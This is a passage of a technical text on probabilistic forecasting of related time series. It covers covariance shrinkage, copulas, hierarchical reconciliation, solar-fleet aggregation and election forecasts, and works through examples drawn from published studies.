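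Suppose all 1,225 true correlations are 0.3 and there are 40 observations. The value of λ that minimises the average squared error is 0.19, which reduces the typical error in a correlation from 0.144 to 0.130. But the shrunk correlations average 0.24, so the standard deviation of the total over 50 series is 9% too low. A forecaster who mainly needs the total should instead shrink each correlation towards their average. If the variances are equal, this leaves the variance of the total unchanged.

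A *factor model* assumes that a few common influences explain most of the dependence. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = D + VVᵀ

where V has a row for each series and a column for each factor, and D here contains the variances of the series' own noise. Two factors for 50 series require 100 loadings in V instead of 1,225 correlations. The model will miss a link that affects only one pair, such as two shops on the same street competing for customers, unless it uses a whole factor for that pair.

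*High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) uses this structure for taxi traffic at 1,214 locations in New York. A full covariance matrix would have 737,505 distinct entries, but with ten factors, D and V together have only 13,354. A neural network with the same weights for every location calculates these entries from each location's recent history, so the covariance can change from hour to hour.

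A *prior* on the covariance matrix also has a shrinking effect. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, use an inverse-Wishart prior, a standard distribution over covariance matrices. If the prior mean is Ψ, the posterior mean is

(kΨ + TS)/(k + T)

so the prior counts as much as k additional observations. Carrara and colleagues take Ψ from the errors of very simple forecasts, such as repeating the last value or last year's value for the same month. This assumes that the errors of simple and better forecasts have similar correlations. They set the strength of the prior by checking how well it predicts errors left out of the fit.

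### Carrying the uncertainty into the forecast

Shrinkage gives a better estimate, but treating that estimate as the true matrix still makes the forecast intervals too narrow. Carrara and colleagues instead average the forecast over the whole posterior distribution of the matrix. This changes the forecast from a normal distribution to a multivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails, especially when there are few observations.

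They applied this to reconciliation, which adjusts separate forecasts of parts and totals so that they add up. The comparison method used a shrunk covariance matrix and treated it as known. On Swiss tourism data for 26 cantons and the national total, accounting for uncertainty in the covariance matrix raised the average coverage of 95% intervals from 83% to 88%. The table shows the 95% intervals for two sets of Australian tourism data, with widths relative to those of the original forecasts.

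| Data | Past observations | Coverage, matrix treated as known | Coverage, matrix uncertain | Width, matrix treated as known | Width, matrix uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 105 series | 55 | 88% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Monthly, 105 series | 110 | 91% | 93% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Quarterly, 84 series | 25 | 86% | 91% | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Quarterly, 84 series | 40 | 87% | 92% | 0.96 | 1.13 |

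The point forecasts were about equally accurate. On the Australian data, the CRPS and energy score improved slightly, and a score that penalises 95% intervals for both width and misses improved substantially. Coverage stayed below 95% in every case, so uncertainty about the covariance matrix explained only part of the shortfall.

Carrara and colleagues also tried using only the most probable matrix under the same posterior. This did worst of all the versions they tested, but the comparison overstates the benefit of averaging because the most probable matrix under an inverse-Wishart distribution has smaller variances than the mean matrix. The difference is large when there are many series. With 27 series and 100 degrees of freedom, the variances in the most probable matrix are 56% of those in the mean matrix.

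### Dependence that changes over time

Correlations can change, for example when a crisis hits several markets at once. A forecaster can estimate them from a recent window or give recent observations more weight, but both methods effectively use less data. If each observation counts 94% as much as the one after it, the estimate is about as noisy as one from 32 equally weighted observations, no matter how long the history is.

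More flexible models need even more data. Salinas and colleagues showed that their network could recover an oscillating covariance in simulated series, but they gave it 24,000 time steps. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) extends the factor structure to errors that are correlated from one step to the next, then uses the latest errors to correct the next forecast. It assumes that every hidden factor has the same pattern of correlation over time, to keep the number of parameters small.

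*Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes a useful test of whether letting correlations vary between forecasts improves the scores. The test reassigns the correlation matrices among the forecasts but keeps each forecast's means and variances. If the scores do not get worse, a fixed correlation matrix would probably do as well.

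Vercellino (2026) compared several of these options in *WIRED*, a software package for forecasting related series. For each series, WIRED combines eight simple forecasting models, giving more weight to those with the best expected CRPS. It then joins the series with a t copula, whose correlations blend one matrix for calm periods and one for stressed periods. Vercellino switched off or replaced one component at a time. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 1,000, on simulated data with four series and 240 past observations. Lower scores are better.

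| Version | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full WIRED system | 6.50 | 14.97 | 9.55 |
| Series sampled independently | 6.50 | 15.15 | 11.41 |
| One fixed correlation matrix | 6.51 | 14.99 | 9.61 |
| Gaussian instead of t copula | 6.50 | 14.96 | 9.64 |
| Equal weights for the eight models | 6.11 | 14.04 | 8.87 |
| Past changes resampled, Gaussian copula | 5.99 | 13.67 | 8.33 |
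| Past changes resampled, series independent | 5.99 | 13.80 | 9.20 |

The dependence layer clearly helped, lowering the variogram score by 16% compared with independent sampling. Letting the correlations change made hardly any difference. Forecasts were worse with adaptive weights than with equal weights. Data for setting the adaptive weights was also limited, since the benchmark predicted each model's next score from only two past ones. The best method, which was much simpler than WIRED, resampled past changes in each series and joined them with a fixed Gaussian copula.

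In one of the four simulated processes the series were independent, so any estimated correlation was pure noise. Using the copula there, with six correlations, 240 observations and some shrinkage, worsened the variogram score only slightly, from 11.50 to 11.53. On daily data for four European stock indices, the copula lowered the score by 44%, although that test covered only eight starting dates.

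### Joint extremes

A correlation describes how series move together on average, which may differ from how they behave in a crisis. *Tail dependence* measures the latter. For high values it is the limit of

P(U₁ > q | U₂ > q)

as q approaches 1, where U₁ and U₂ are the levels of the two series on their own marginal distributions. At a correlation of 0.5, this limit is zero under a Gaussian copula, as noted earlier, but 0.25 under a t copula with four degrees of freedom. Critics of the copula models that financial firms used before the 2008 crisis focused on their lack of tail dependence, since markets tend to crash together.

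More data does not correct the error from using a copula of the wrong shape. Ng and Tao simulated three series from a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence for low values only, and estimated the chance that all three would fall below a low threshold. In one setting with 4,000 observations, the typical error was 1.16 percentage points with a Gaussian copula and 0.44 with a Clayton copula. The Gaussian model's 95% intervals contained the true probability only about 12% of the time.

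But a short history can't show which shape is right. In 40 observations, only about two will exceed a series' 95th percentile, and perhaps one or neither will coincide with an extreme in another series. The choice also matters less for moderately rare events. Watts tried a Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence for high values, and found no clear improvement for basketball. In Vercellino's simulations, the t copula's variogram score was only 1% better than the Gaussian copula's.

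With plenty of data, a model can learn the shape of the dependence between series. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* uses ten-minute returns on nine cryptocurrencies over nine months of 2022, about 39,000 time steps. After fitting a separate marginal model to each currency, the method gradually adds noise to the transformed data until no dependence remains. It then trains a neural network to distinguish the original data from the independent noise, and the network's output gives the copula's density. When more than two currencies had extreme returns, the method's CRPS was 0.00322, compared with 0.00361 and 0.00372 for two diffusion models that learn all the series together. Those models also gave almost no probability to four or more simultaneous extremes, while the diffusion copula still gave them some.

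This is weaker evidence for the copula than it looks, because the CRPS evaluates one series at a time and heavier-tailed marginal forecasts could explain the gain. Over all time steps, the new method had the worst CRPS of the three. The comparison also did not include a Gaussian or t copula with the same marginals, which would have shown whether the more complicated copula was necessary.

### Forecasting the total directly

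A planner who needs only the total can treat past totals as a single series and forecast that. The past errors of this forecast already reflect all the correlations between the regions, so the planner doesn't need to estimate a correlation for each pair.

A joint model of the parts should forecast the total at least as well, on average squared error, if the forecaster knows the true process, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it. *Comparing density forecasts of aggregated time series via bootstrap* (Grigoletto, 2015) compares three ways of forecasting US inflation from ten years of monthly data. The first is a vector autoregression for four components (food, energy, other goods and other services), the second is a separate autoregression for each component, and the third is one autoregression for overall inflation. Grigoletto repeatedly resampled each model's past errors and re-estimated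 the model, so the forecast distributions include uncertainty about the coefficients. The table shows the typical error one month ahead, in percentage points.

| Method | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 | 1984–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model of the components | 0.449 | 0.280 | 0.390 |
| Separate models, then combined | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.380 |
| Overall inflation directly | 0.387 | 0.259 | 0.359 |

Grigoletto also tested whether outcomes missed the 95% intervals at the right rate and without clustering. For 1984 to 2014, only the direct forecasts passed at the 5% level for all three horizons, from one to three months. For 1970 to 1983, none of the methods passed.

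The joint model's problem probably came more from its coefficients than from its correlations. A vector autoregression for four series has 16 coefficients for each month of history it uses, while the direct model has one. The result therefore doesn't count against adding a copula to good separate forecasts. In Grigoletto's simulations, the joint model's one-step-ahead error was 11% to 21% lower than the direct forecast's when the components helped predict each other or behaved very differently, although most of this advantage disappeared at longer horizons.

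Parts are often noisier than their total, which is another reason to forecast the total directly. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) adds up forecasts of the parts as if they were independent, then shifts the result towards the mean of a direct forecast of the total. This can correct the centre of the distribution, but it does not supply the missing covariances.

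A method that forecasts a total well may forecast its parts poorly. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compared 19 methods on data from an online marketplace. The method already in use ranked near the top for the total, but it fell towards the bottom as the total was split into up to 625 groups.

Direct forecasting also works for a joint event, if it has happened often enough to count. Watts counted how often each player had reached all three thresholds before, with a small adjustment to avoid probabilities of zero. At the 75th percentile, counting had a log loss of 0.251, almost as good as the copula's 0.249. But it cannot distinguish between combinations that a player has never achieved. A direct forecast of a total does not show which region will be short of power, and it becomes unreliable when the parts change, for example when the company takes on an eleventh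 region.

### When there is no history to estimate from

If each decision concerns one series, the marginal forecasts are enough. A manager ordering stock for one shop does not need to know how its sales vary with those of other shops. The correlations matter when shops share a warehouse, because the warehouse has to meet their total demand.

If the decision does depend on several series but there are no past errors, the forecaster can try a range of correlations. For the planner's ten regions, with normal forecasts, the results are:

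| Assumed correlation | Standard deviation of the total | 95% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 1,052 |
| 0.2 | 52.9 | 1,087 |
| 0.5 | 74.2 | 1,122 |
| 0.8 | 90.6 | 1,149 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,164 |

Suppose the company accepts a shortage on 5% of evenings. Then 1,150 megawatts is enough for any correlation up to 0.81, and a precise estimate would probably not change the decision. With 1,100 megawatts, the decision depends on whether the correlation exceeds 0.30, so it may be worth collecting data or buying extra capacity.

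### Choosing a method

1. Identify the statistic that the decision depends on. If it concerns one series at a time, or is an expected total, use the marginal forecasts.
2. If it is a single total with a long record and stable parts, forecast it directly.
3. Otherwise, calculate it under several plausible correlations, including zero. If the decision stays the same, there is no need to estimate them.
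4. If the decision changes, estimate the correlations from past forecast errors. With many series or a short history, use shrinkage or a few common factors, and include the remaining uncertainty in the forecast.
5. If the decision depends on joint extremes, repeat the calculation with a copula that has tail dependence.
6. Compare the result with independent sampling on dates that played no part in the estimation, and keep the estimated dependence only if it improves the forecast of the statistic in question.

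## Forecasting totals from forecasts of the parts

A grid operator may receive a separate forecast for each solar farm, often from several suppliers, but has to plan for the farms' combined output. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of combining such forecasts for 751 solar sites in the territory of MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. The forecasts, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), gave 99 quantiles for each site and each hour of the next day. The team used eleven months of 2019 for estimation and one month for testing.

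One method drew each site's output independently and summed the draws. Another summed the sites' quantiles, so the fleet's 95% quantile was the sum of the 751 sites' 95% quantiles. The third joined the sites with a Gaussian copula, using correlations estimated from the probability integral transforms (PITs) of past site forecasts.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Coverage of 60% intervals |
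|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 13.7% | 874 | 7.3% |
| Summed site quantiles | 97.2% | 14,727 | 80.2% |
| Gaussian copula | 78.2% | 7,438 | 50.4% |

Independent sampling ignores the weather that the sites share, so its intervals were less than an eighth as wide as the copula's. Adding quantiles instead assumes perfect dependence, which made the intervals too wide. Between 9 am and 1 pm, even the 60% intervals contained every outcome.

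The widths also give a rough idea of how strongly the sites depend on each other. As the average correlation goes from 0 to 1, the variance of a total rises in a straight line from its value under independence to its value under perfect dependence. If the site forecasts were normal, the average correlation in the copula would therefore be about

(7,438² − 874²)/(14,727² − 874²) = 0.25

with more weight on the sites whose output is most uncertain.

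The copula's intervals still missed too often, mainly because the intervals for individual sites did. The site intervals had about the right coverage from 10 am to 1 pm, but too little early and late in the day. A copula leaves each site's forecast unchanged, so if most site forecasts are wrong in the same way at the same hour, the forecast of the total is too. At 3 pm, the copula's intervals for the fleet contained almost none of the outcomes. If a winter day has eight usable hours, one such hour lowers the average coverage from 90% to 79%.

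### Calibrating the total

The same team later added a correction to the fleet forecast. In *CoCopula* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2026), they first combine the sites with a Gaussian copula, as before, and then adjust the fleet intervals using past errors. The simplest version of this adjustment, *conformalized quantile regression*, works as follows:

1. For each past hour, calculate how far the outcome fell outside the fleet interval from L to U: s = max(L − y, y − U). This is negative if the outcome fell inside.
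2. Sort the n values of s. For a 90% interval, take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 past hours, this is the 90th smallest.
3. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by this amount, or inwards if it is negative.

The corrected interval has at least 90% coverage on average if the new hour is *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that any ordering of the hours would be equally likely. Solar power doesn't meet this condition because errors at sunrise differ from errors at noon. CoCopula therefore gives more weight to past hours that resemble the new one in time of day, season and the previous day's output.

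The test covered July to December in three grid regions: MISO, ERCOT in Texas and SPP in the central plains. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals for total output.

| Fleet forecast | MISO | ERCOT | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 12.7% | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| Copula | 65.5% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Copula, same correction for every hour | 88.5% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| CoCopula | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
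| NREL's direct fleet forecast | 80.9% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| NREL's direct fleet forecast, corrected as in CoCopula | 94.9% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

CoCopula's intervals were about twice as wide as the uncorrected copula's in ERCOT and SPP, but only 18% wider in MISO. Part of the improvement in MISO came from changing which hours got wide intervals. On one example day, the correction narrowed the midday intervals.

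Moradi and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. CoCopula always scored within 8% of NREL's corrected fleet forecast. An operator with only site forecasts and a record of past fleet output can therefore do nearly as well as one with a dedicated fleet forecast.

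The study did not apply the correction to the independent forecasts, so it does not show how much the copula still contributes after calibration. The correction also applies only to the fleet total. An operator who wants to forecast the output of the northern half of the fleet, or the difference between two zones, has to calibrate that forecast separately.

### Making the forecasts add up

When an organisation forecasts both the parts and the total, the forecasts usually disagree. The planner's regional forecasts might add up to 180 megawatts while a separate model for the whole company predicts 192. Point forecasts are *coherent* if the parts add up to the total, and a probabilistic forecast is coherent if this holds in every draw.

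*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes two simple ways to get coherent forecasts, in which the parts add up to the total. *Bottom-up* forecasting adds up the forecasts of the parts and ignores any direct forecast of the total. *Top-down* forecasting divides a forecast of the total among the parts, usually in their historical proportions. *Reconciliation* instead uses all the forecasts and adjusts them to make them coherent.

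The standard adjustment is a projection. Let ỹ be the list of separate forecasts and W the covariance matrix of their errors. Let A be the matrix that calculates the disagreement, here the sum of the parts minus the total. The reconciled forecasts are then

ŷ = ỹ − WAᵀ(AWAᵀ)⁻¹Aỹ

Suppose the planner forecasts 100 megawatts for region 1, 80 for region 2 and 192 for the total. Write e₁, e₂ and e_T for the errors of the three forecasts, and d = e₁ + e₂ − e_T. The total is 12 megawatts higher than the sum of the parts, and the formula changes each forecast by

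12 × Cov(eᵢ, d)/Var(d)

If the errors are independent, with variances of 100, 50 and 150, then Var(d) = 300 and the errors' covariances with d are 100, 50 and −150.

| Forecast | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 100 | +4 | 104 |
| Region 2 | 80 | +2 | 82 |
| Total | 192 | −6 | 186 |

Reconciliation changes the least certain forecasts the most. If the two regional errors instead have a covariance of 50, the sum of the regional forecasts is less reliable, so the reconciled total stays closer to the direct forecast. The reconciled forecasts are then 104.5 and 83 for the regions and 187.5 for the total.

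In practice W has to be estimated from past errors. *MinT* (minimum trace) reconciliation, the most common version, often shrinks this estimate. Carrara and colleagues found that treating the estimate as exact tends to make the intervals too narrow.

### Coherent forecasts can have the wrong spread

The planner's reconciled point forecasts add up to 186, but this doesn't determine how uncertain the total is. Suppose the planner keeps the original variances of 100 and 50 for the two regions. With the same coherent point forecasts, the total has a standard deviation of 6.1 megawatts if the correlation between the regions is −0.8, 12.2 if they are independent and 16.2 if the correlation is 0.8.

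Reconciling complete draws does not solve this problem either. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), which documents a reconciliation software package, describes applying the projection to each draw separately. This makes every draw coherent, but the spread still depends on how the original draws were combined.

In the planner's example with independent errors, the reconciled total is half the direct forecast of the total plus half the sum of the regional forecasts. If the planner draws the three forecasts independently, the reconciled total has a standard deviation of 8.7 megawatts. If the planner first sorts each forecast's draws, so that high values are paired with high values, the standard deviation is 14.7 megawatts. The smaller figure is right if the three forecast errors are independent. But a cold evening that raises demand above the regional forecasts will probably also raise it above the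 company-wide forecast.

Coherence leaves most of the forecast undetermined. In a hierarchy with 76 regions, eight states and a national total, it imposes nine equations on 85 numbers. Hu and Kang show how much this can matter in their two-store example, where demands are independent and gamma-distributed with means of 40 and 60. Management wants the stores' combined stock to be 85. Each unit of unmet demand costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second, and each unsold unit costs 1 at either.

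| Way of reaching a total of 85 | Store 1 | Store 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection weighted by the variances | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144 |
| Projection with equal weights | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123 |
| Equal split | 42.5 | 42.5 | 97 |
| Lowest expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91 |

All four are coherent, but an arbitrary equal split costs much less than either projection. The projections don't account for how expensive it is to run out at the first store.

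Counts and other restricted quantities are harder to reconcile. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* notes that most probabilistic reconciliation methods were developed for unbounded continuous variables. A projection applied to small counts can produce fractions or negative numbers.

### Reconciled influenza forecasts

*Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* (Gibson, Moran and colleagues, 2021) tested reconciliation on forecasts that teams had submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness in ten regions and in the whole country, one to four weeks ahead. The national figure is a population-weighted average of the regional ones, but many models forecast it separately.

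Projecting point forecasts with equal weights can never increase their total squared error. The true values are coherent, so moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent point cannot take them further from the truth. But individual forecasts can still get worse. Suppose the national value is the average of two equally large regions, the true values are all 1, and the forecasts are 0.5 for each region and 1 for the nation. The projection changes all three forecasts to 2/3. The mean squared error falls from 1/6 to 1/9, but the national forecast, which was correct, is now too low by 1/3.

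The guarantee does not apply to probabilistic scores. Gibson and colleagues added random variation to this example and scored the probability given to the correct value, rounded to one decimal place. Projection lowered the squared error in every draw, but the score fell from 0.32 to 0 because projection moved the national forecasts away from the correct value without moving the regional ones far enough to reach it.

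The test on real forecasts covered 83 combinations of model and season. It used both independent and sorted draws, each with equal weights and with weights based on population. The table shows the share of combinations in which the score improved. The score was based on either the probability of the exact rounded value or the probability of a range around it.

| Method | Exact value | Range around it |
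|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, equal weights | 64% | 65% |
| Sorted draws, equal weights | 51% | 90% |
| Independent draws, population weights | 79% | 53% |
| Sorted draws, population weights | 31% | 57% |
| Bottom-up | 39% | 59% |

Despite the 79% figure, the average improvement was small, at only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were in the regions, while the median score for the nation fell by 0.0008.

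The best method depended on the score, apparently because the methods changed the spread in different ways. Independent draws with population weights made the regional forecasts wider and the national one narrower. The score for the exact value penalises overconfidence heavily, so the wider regional forecasts did better on it. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the score for a range may be more relevant elsewhere, since it is closer to standard measures such as the CRPS. Both scores are calculated for one region at a time, so neither tests whether independent or sorted draws better describe how the regions vary together.

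### Quantiles of coherent forecasts

As with the planner's ten regions, the quantiles for the parts generally don't add up to the same quantile for the total, even if every draw is coherent. Many organisations publish a table of quantiles for every region, state and country, and readers expect the rows to add up.

Hu and Kang measured the discrepancy using quarterly overnight trips in Australia from 1998 to 2017. They forecast 76 regions, eight states and the national total one quarter ahead from 28 starting dates. At each date, they fitted a separate model to each series and formed a joint normal distribution using a shrunk covariance matrix of past errors.

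They then calculated the national 95th percentile in two ways. The first takes the 95th percentile of each separate forecast and reconciles these numbers. The second reconciles the whole distribution and then takes its national 95th percentile. With bottom-up reconciliation, the first method adds up the regional percentiles, and its result was about 3.2 million trips higher than the second's at every date. The table shows the median difference as a share of the width of the reconciled 90% interval.

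| Level | Bottom-up | MinT |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 159.9% | 115.3% |
| States | 64.3% | 38.5% |
| Regions | 0% | 10.9% |

The national 90% interval was therefore about 2 million trips wide. By the quantile rule for normal forecasts, this gap means the regional standard deviations add up to 4.2 times the national one. Both calculations use the same model, and the comparison does not involve actual visitor numbers, so it measures the error from adding quantiles but not whether the reconciled interval has the right coverage.

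No choice of weights avoids the problem. Hu and Kang prove that for a linear adjustment to preserve quantiles other than the median for every normal forecast, each adjusted value must depend on at most one original value, with a positive weight. A total of two or more freely varying parts cannot meet this condition.

An organisation that needs its published numbers to add up can publish expected values, which add up if the draws are coherent. It can also publish a few complete draws as scenarios. The quantiles should come from the draws for each series, with a note explaining why they don't add up.

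### Modelling the parts jointly

One can build a joint model of the parts instead of reconciling separate forecasts. Bertani, Jensen and Satopää (2025) prove in *Joint Bottom-Up Method for Probabilistic Forecasting of Hierarchical Time Series* that the correct joint distribution of the parts is enough to achieve the best possible expected score at every level of the hierarchy. The totals are sums of the parts, so they add no uncertainty.

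That distribution is hard to estimate. Their Bayesian model predicts each part from past values of all the parts and estimates the covariance of the shocks at the same time. A filter first selects a few past values as predictors for each series, and the model then shrinks the coefficients of those that prove unhelpful.

They tested this on monthly Australian tourism from 1998 to 2019, split into 77 regions and four purposes of travel, which gives 308 series at the lowest level. Each forecast used eight years of data and looked up to 12 months ahead. With 24 predictors per series, the joint model's scores were:

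- at least 17% better at every level than those of classical bottom-up forecasting, which models each series separately;
- at least 6% better at every level than those of other existing methods, including MinT;
- typically about 10% better than those of the same model with independent shocks.

The comparison with independent shocks is the most informative about dependence, because the classical method also does not use the other series' past values as predictors. An ordinary vector autoregression, which does not shrink its coefficients, was also typically about 10% worse than the joint model. The lack of shrinkage may help explain why Grigoletto's unshrunk joint model of inflation did worse than forecasting the total directly.

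The second test used sales of 149 hobby products at Walmart. Each total was one product's sales over a period of one to six months. The joint model was on average at least 2% better than the other existing methods, although two of them did slightly better for six-month totals. There were only 12 test periods, and they overlapped.

It was also 26% better than the same model with independent shocks. Bertani and colleagues attribute that model's poor result to biased coefficients. With only 36 usable months, its coefficients captured simultaneous movements in sales as if they were effects of past sales, and its forecasts were centred in the wrong place. Most of the gain probably did not come from a better spread for the totals, because each total covers a single product, and correlation between the shocks to different products does not directly affect its variance.

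Correlation between products matters when a shop wants to avoid running out of many at once. Bertani and colleagues used each forecast to set order quantities so that no more than a chosen number of products would run out, with 80%, 90% or 95% confidence. They set every product's order at the same quantile of its forecast demand. Allowing up to 45 products to run out, with 80% confidence, required ordering the 73rd percentile on average, while allowing only one, with 95% confidence, required the 99.8th.

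Every method allowed too many products to run out too often. The joint model came closest to the stated confidence in every case. Most of the existing methods failed almost completely at the strictest limits. These limits depend on both the far tail of the demand forecasts and the correlations, so the test does not separate their effects.

The joint model took hours to estimate, while many of the alternatives took minutes. When there are thousands of products, Bertani and colleagues suggest dividing them into groups and assuming that the groups are independent. But this would leave out the covariance between groups and could again make the overall total look too certain.

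### Annual averages from quarterly forecasts

A central bank may have a forecast distribution for growth in each of the next four quarters but need one for average growth over the year. Many banks use direct forecasts, with a separate model for each horizon, so they have no simulated paths to average. *Density Forecast Transformations* (Mogliani and Odendahl, 2025) combines the separate distributions into a joint distribution with a Gaussian copula, using correlations between the probability integral transforms of past forecasts.

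Annual-average growth compares the average level of GDP in one year with the average in the year before. For a forecast made at the end of a year, the part that is still uncertain is approximately

Y₁ + ¾Y₂ + ½Y₃ + ¼Y₄

where Y₁ to Y₄ are the growth rates in the next four quarters. Growth in the first quarter counts most because it raises the level of GDP for the whole year.

Suppose quarterly growth keeps 60% of its previous deviation from average and receives a new shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A shock in the first quarter affects all four growth rates, so their forecast errors are positively correlated. The correct standard deviation of annual-average growth is 1.07 percentage points, but a forecaster who treats these errors as independent gets 0.75. That forecaster's nominal 90% interval extends 1.2 points either side of the forecast instead of 1.8, and covers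 only 75% of outcomes.

Overall scores can make this error look small. Mogliani and Odendahl consider the sum of 12 monthly growth rates with the same persistence. Accounting for the dependence improves the CRPS by only about 7%, although a 90% interval that ignores it would contain the sum just 63% of the time. Scores that focus on the tails improve by 15% to 18%.

A similar pattern appeared in real data. The US inflation analysis converted monthly forecasts of the year-on-year rate into annual averages for 1986 to 2022. The GDP analysis built annual averages for 2002 to 2015 from published quarterly forecasts. The table shows the improvement from using the copula instead of assuming independence.

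| Score | Inflation, 37 years | GDP growth, 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 9% | 2.5% |
| CRPS with more weight on the tails | 21% | 2.3% |
| Score for the 10% quantile | 28% | 25% |

In 2001 and 2011, the inflation forecasts that assumed independence assigned no probability to the rate that occurred. For GDP, the copula's forecast for 2008 assigned more probability to very low growth, because weak quarters tend to follow each other. The GDP sample is too short for a formal test, and its correlations came from only 32 past forecasts at each horizon.

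The copula does not help when growth in one quarter is only weakly related to growth in the next. In simulations with very low persistence, it did slightly worse than assuming independence, probably because of errors in the estimated correlations. With moderate persistence, it did clearly better, and its advantage was about the same whether the correlations were estimated from 25 or 200 past forecasts.

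Forecasting the annual average directly does not require correlations, but it can make poor use of recent information. Mogliani and Odendahl compared the copula with a model that predicts each annual average from the previous one. In a simplified example with two periods per year, the copula's mean squared error for the next year was about 20% to 40% lower, depending on the persistence. The previous annual average combines the latest growth rate with older ones that are less useful for forecasting. For the year after next, the two methods were about equally accurate. A direct model that also used the latest quarter as a predictor would probably lose less accuracy for the next year, but they did not test one.

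## Election forecasts built from correlated state results

In a US presidential election, each state has a number of electoral votes roughly in proportion to its population, and nearly every state gives all of them to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to become president.

The forecast of the winner is therefore a forecast of a weighted total. Let Wᵢ be 1 if a candidate wins state i and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be the state's electoral votes. The forecaster wants

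P(ΣvᵢWᵢ ≥ 270)

A candidate's expected number of electoral votes depends only on the probability of winning each state. The chance of reaching 270 also depends on which states the candidate tends to win together.

### Why polls in different states miss in the same direction

The error from the chance selection of respondents is independent between polls and mostly averages out over many of them. Other errors affect many polls at once. In 2016, for example, polls in several Midwestern states overestimated support for Hillary Clinton. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, attribute this partly to samples with too many highly educated voters, which the pollsters had failed to correct.

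Voters can also change their minds after the last polls, and these changes tend to be national. States differ greatly in how they vote, but Gelman and colleagues point out that their swings from one election to the next are highly correlated. A candidate who does better than expected in one state will therefore probably do so in others.

### The 2024 race with and without correlations

Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, measured how much these correlations mattered in ten competitive states from June to 25 October 2024. They used polls, economic data and prices from Polymarket, a betting market where a contract pays $1 if the Democrat wins a given state. Polling averages can move because voters change their minds or because polling errors change, and the market prices help to separate the two. Two common factors explained 94% of the movement in voter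 preferences. One was a gradual trend towards the Democrats, and the other changed direction sharply around the time Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as their candidate.

They then simulated the election 10,000 times, giving every state outside the ten to its clear favourite. In the main version, the two factors drove the results in all ten states. In the other, they drew each state's result independently, using the same win probability as in the main version.

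| | With correlations | Independent states |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's expected electoral votes | 240.2 | 240.2 |
| Standard deviation | 26.4 | 13.4 |
| Chance that Donald Trump wins | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| Chance that Harris wins | 15.8% | 3.2% |

Harris's most direct route to victory explains most of the difference. With 203 electoral votes from safe states, she would reach 270 by winning Virginia, Minnesota, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania was the least likely of the five, with a 12.2% chance of a Harris win. In the correlated simulation, she won the other four in practically every draw in which she won Pennsylvania, so her chance of winning all five was also about 12.2%. If the state results were independent, that chance would be the product of the five probabilities, which is 1.0%.

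The two versions are opposite extremes. Having only two factors rules out a late surprise in a single state and implies that a win in Pennsylvania would have made Michigan and Wisconsin certain, which is hard to believe. A model with the same state probabilities but some state-specific error would probably have put Trump's chance between 84.2% and 96.8%.

The joint draws also show how the forecast should change on election night as states report. No formula for conditional updates is necessary, because the forecaster can simply keep the draws that match the results so far. Harris had similar chances in Pennsylvania and North Carolina, but a win in each would have had different implications:

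| Harris's chance of winning | Michigan | Wisconsin | Nevada | Georgia | The election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 40% | 24% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| After winning Pennsylvania | 100% | 100% | 81% | 48% | 100% |
| After winning North Carolina | 86% | 84% | 94% | 62% | 85% |

If the states were independent, a win in Pennsylvania would leave her chances in the other states unchanged and raise her chance of winning the election only to 19.5%.

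Correlations also affect which states look most important. Chernov and colleagues rank each state by the sum of Harris's chance of winning the election if she wins the state and Trump's chance if he wins it. Pennsylvania comes first in the correlated simulation. If state results were independent, Florida would come first because it has so many electoral votes, even though Harris had less than a 1% chance of winning there.

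### Why independence favours the leader

Harris needed about 30 more electoral votes than her expected total to win. That gap was 1.1 standard deviations when the forecast included correlations between states and 2.2 when it treated the states as independent. Assuming independence makes the total look more predictable, so the leading candidate looks safer.

The effect grows with the number of states. Suppose there are 51 states of equal size and one candidate has a 60% chance in each. That candidate has a 93% chance of winning a majority if the states are independent, but only a 60% chance if all the states vote the same way.

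Correlation between state results raises the trailing candidate's chance of winning, because electoral votes are added across states and shared errors accumulate in the total. In the earlier ranking example, correlation raised the favourite's chance instead, because shared errors cancel in the difference between two series.

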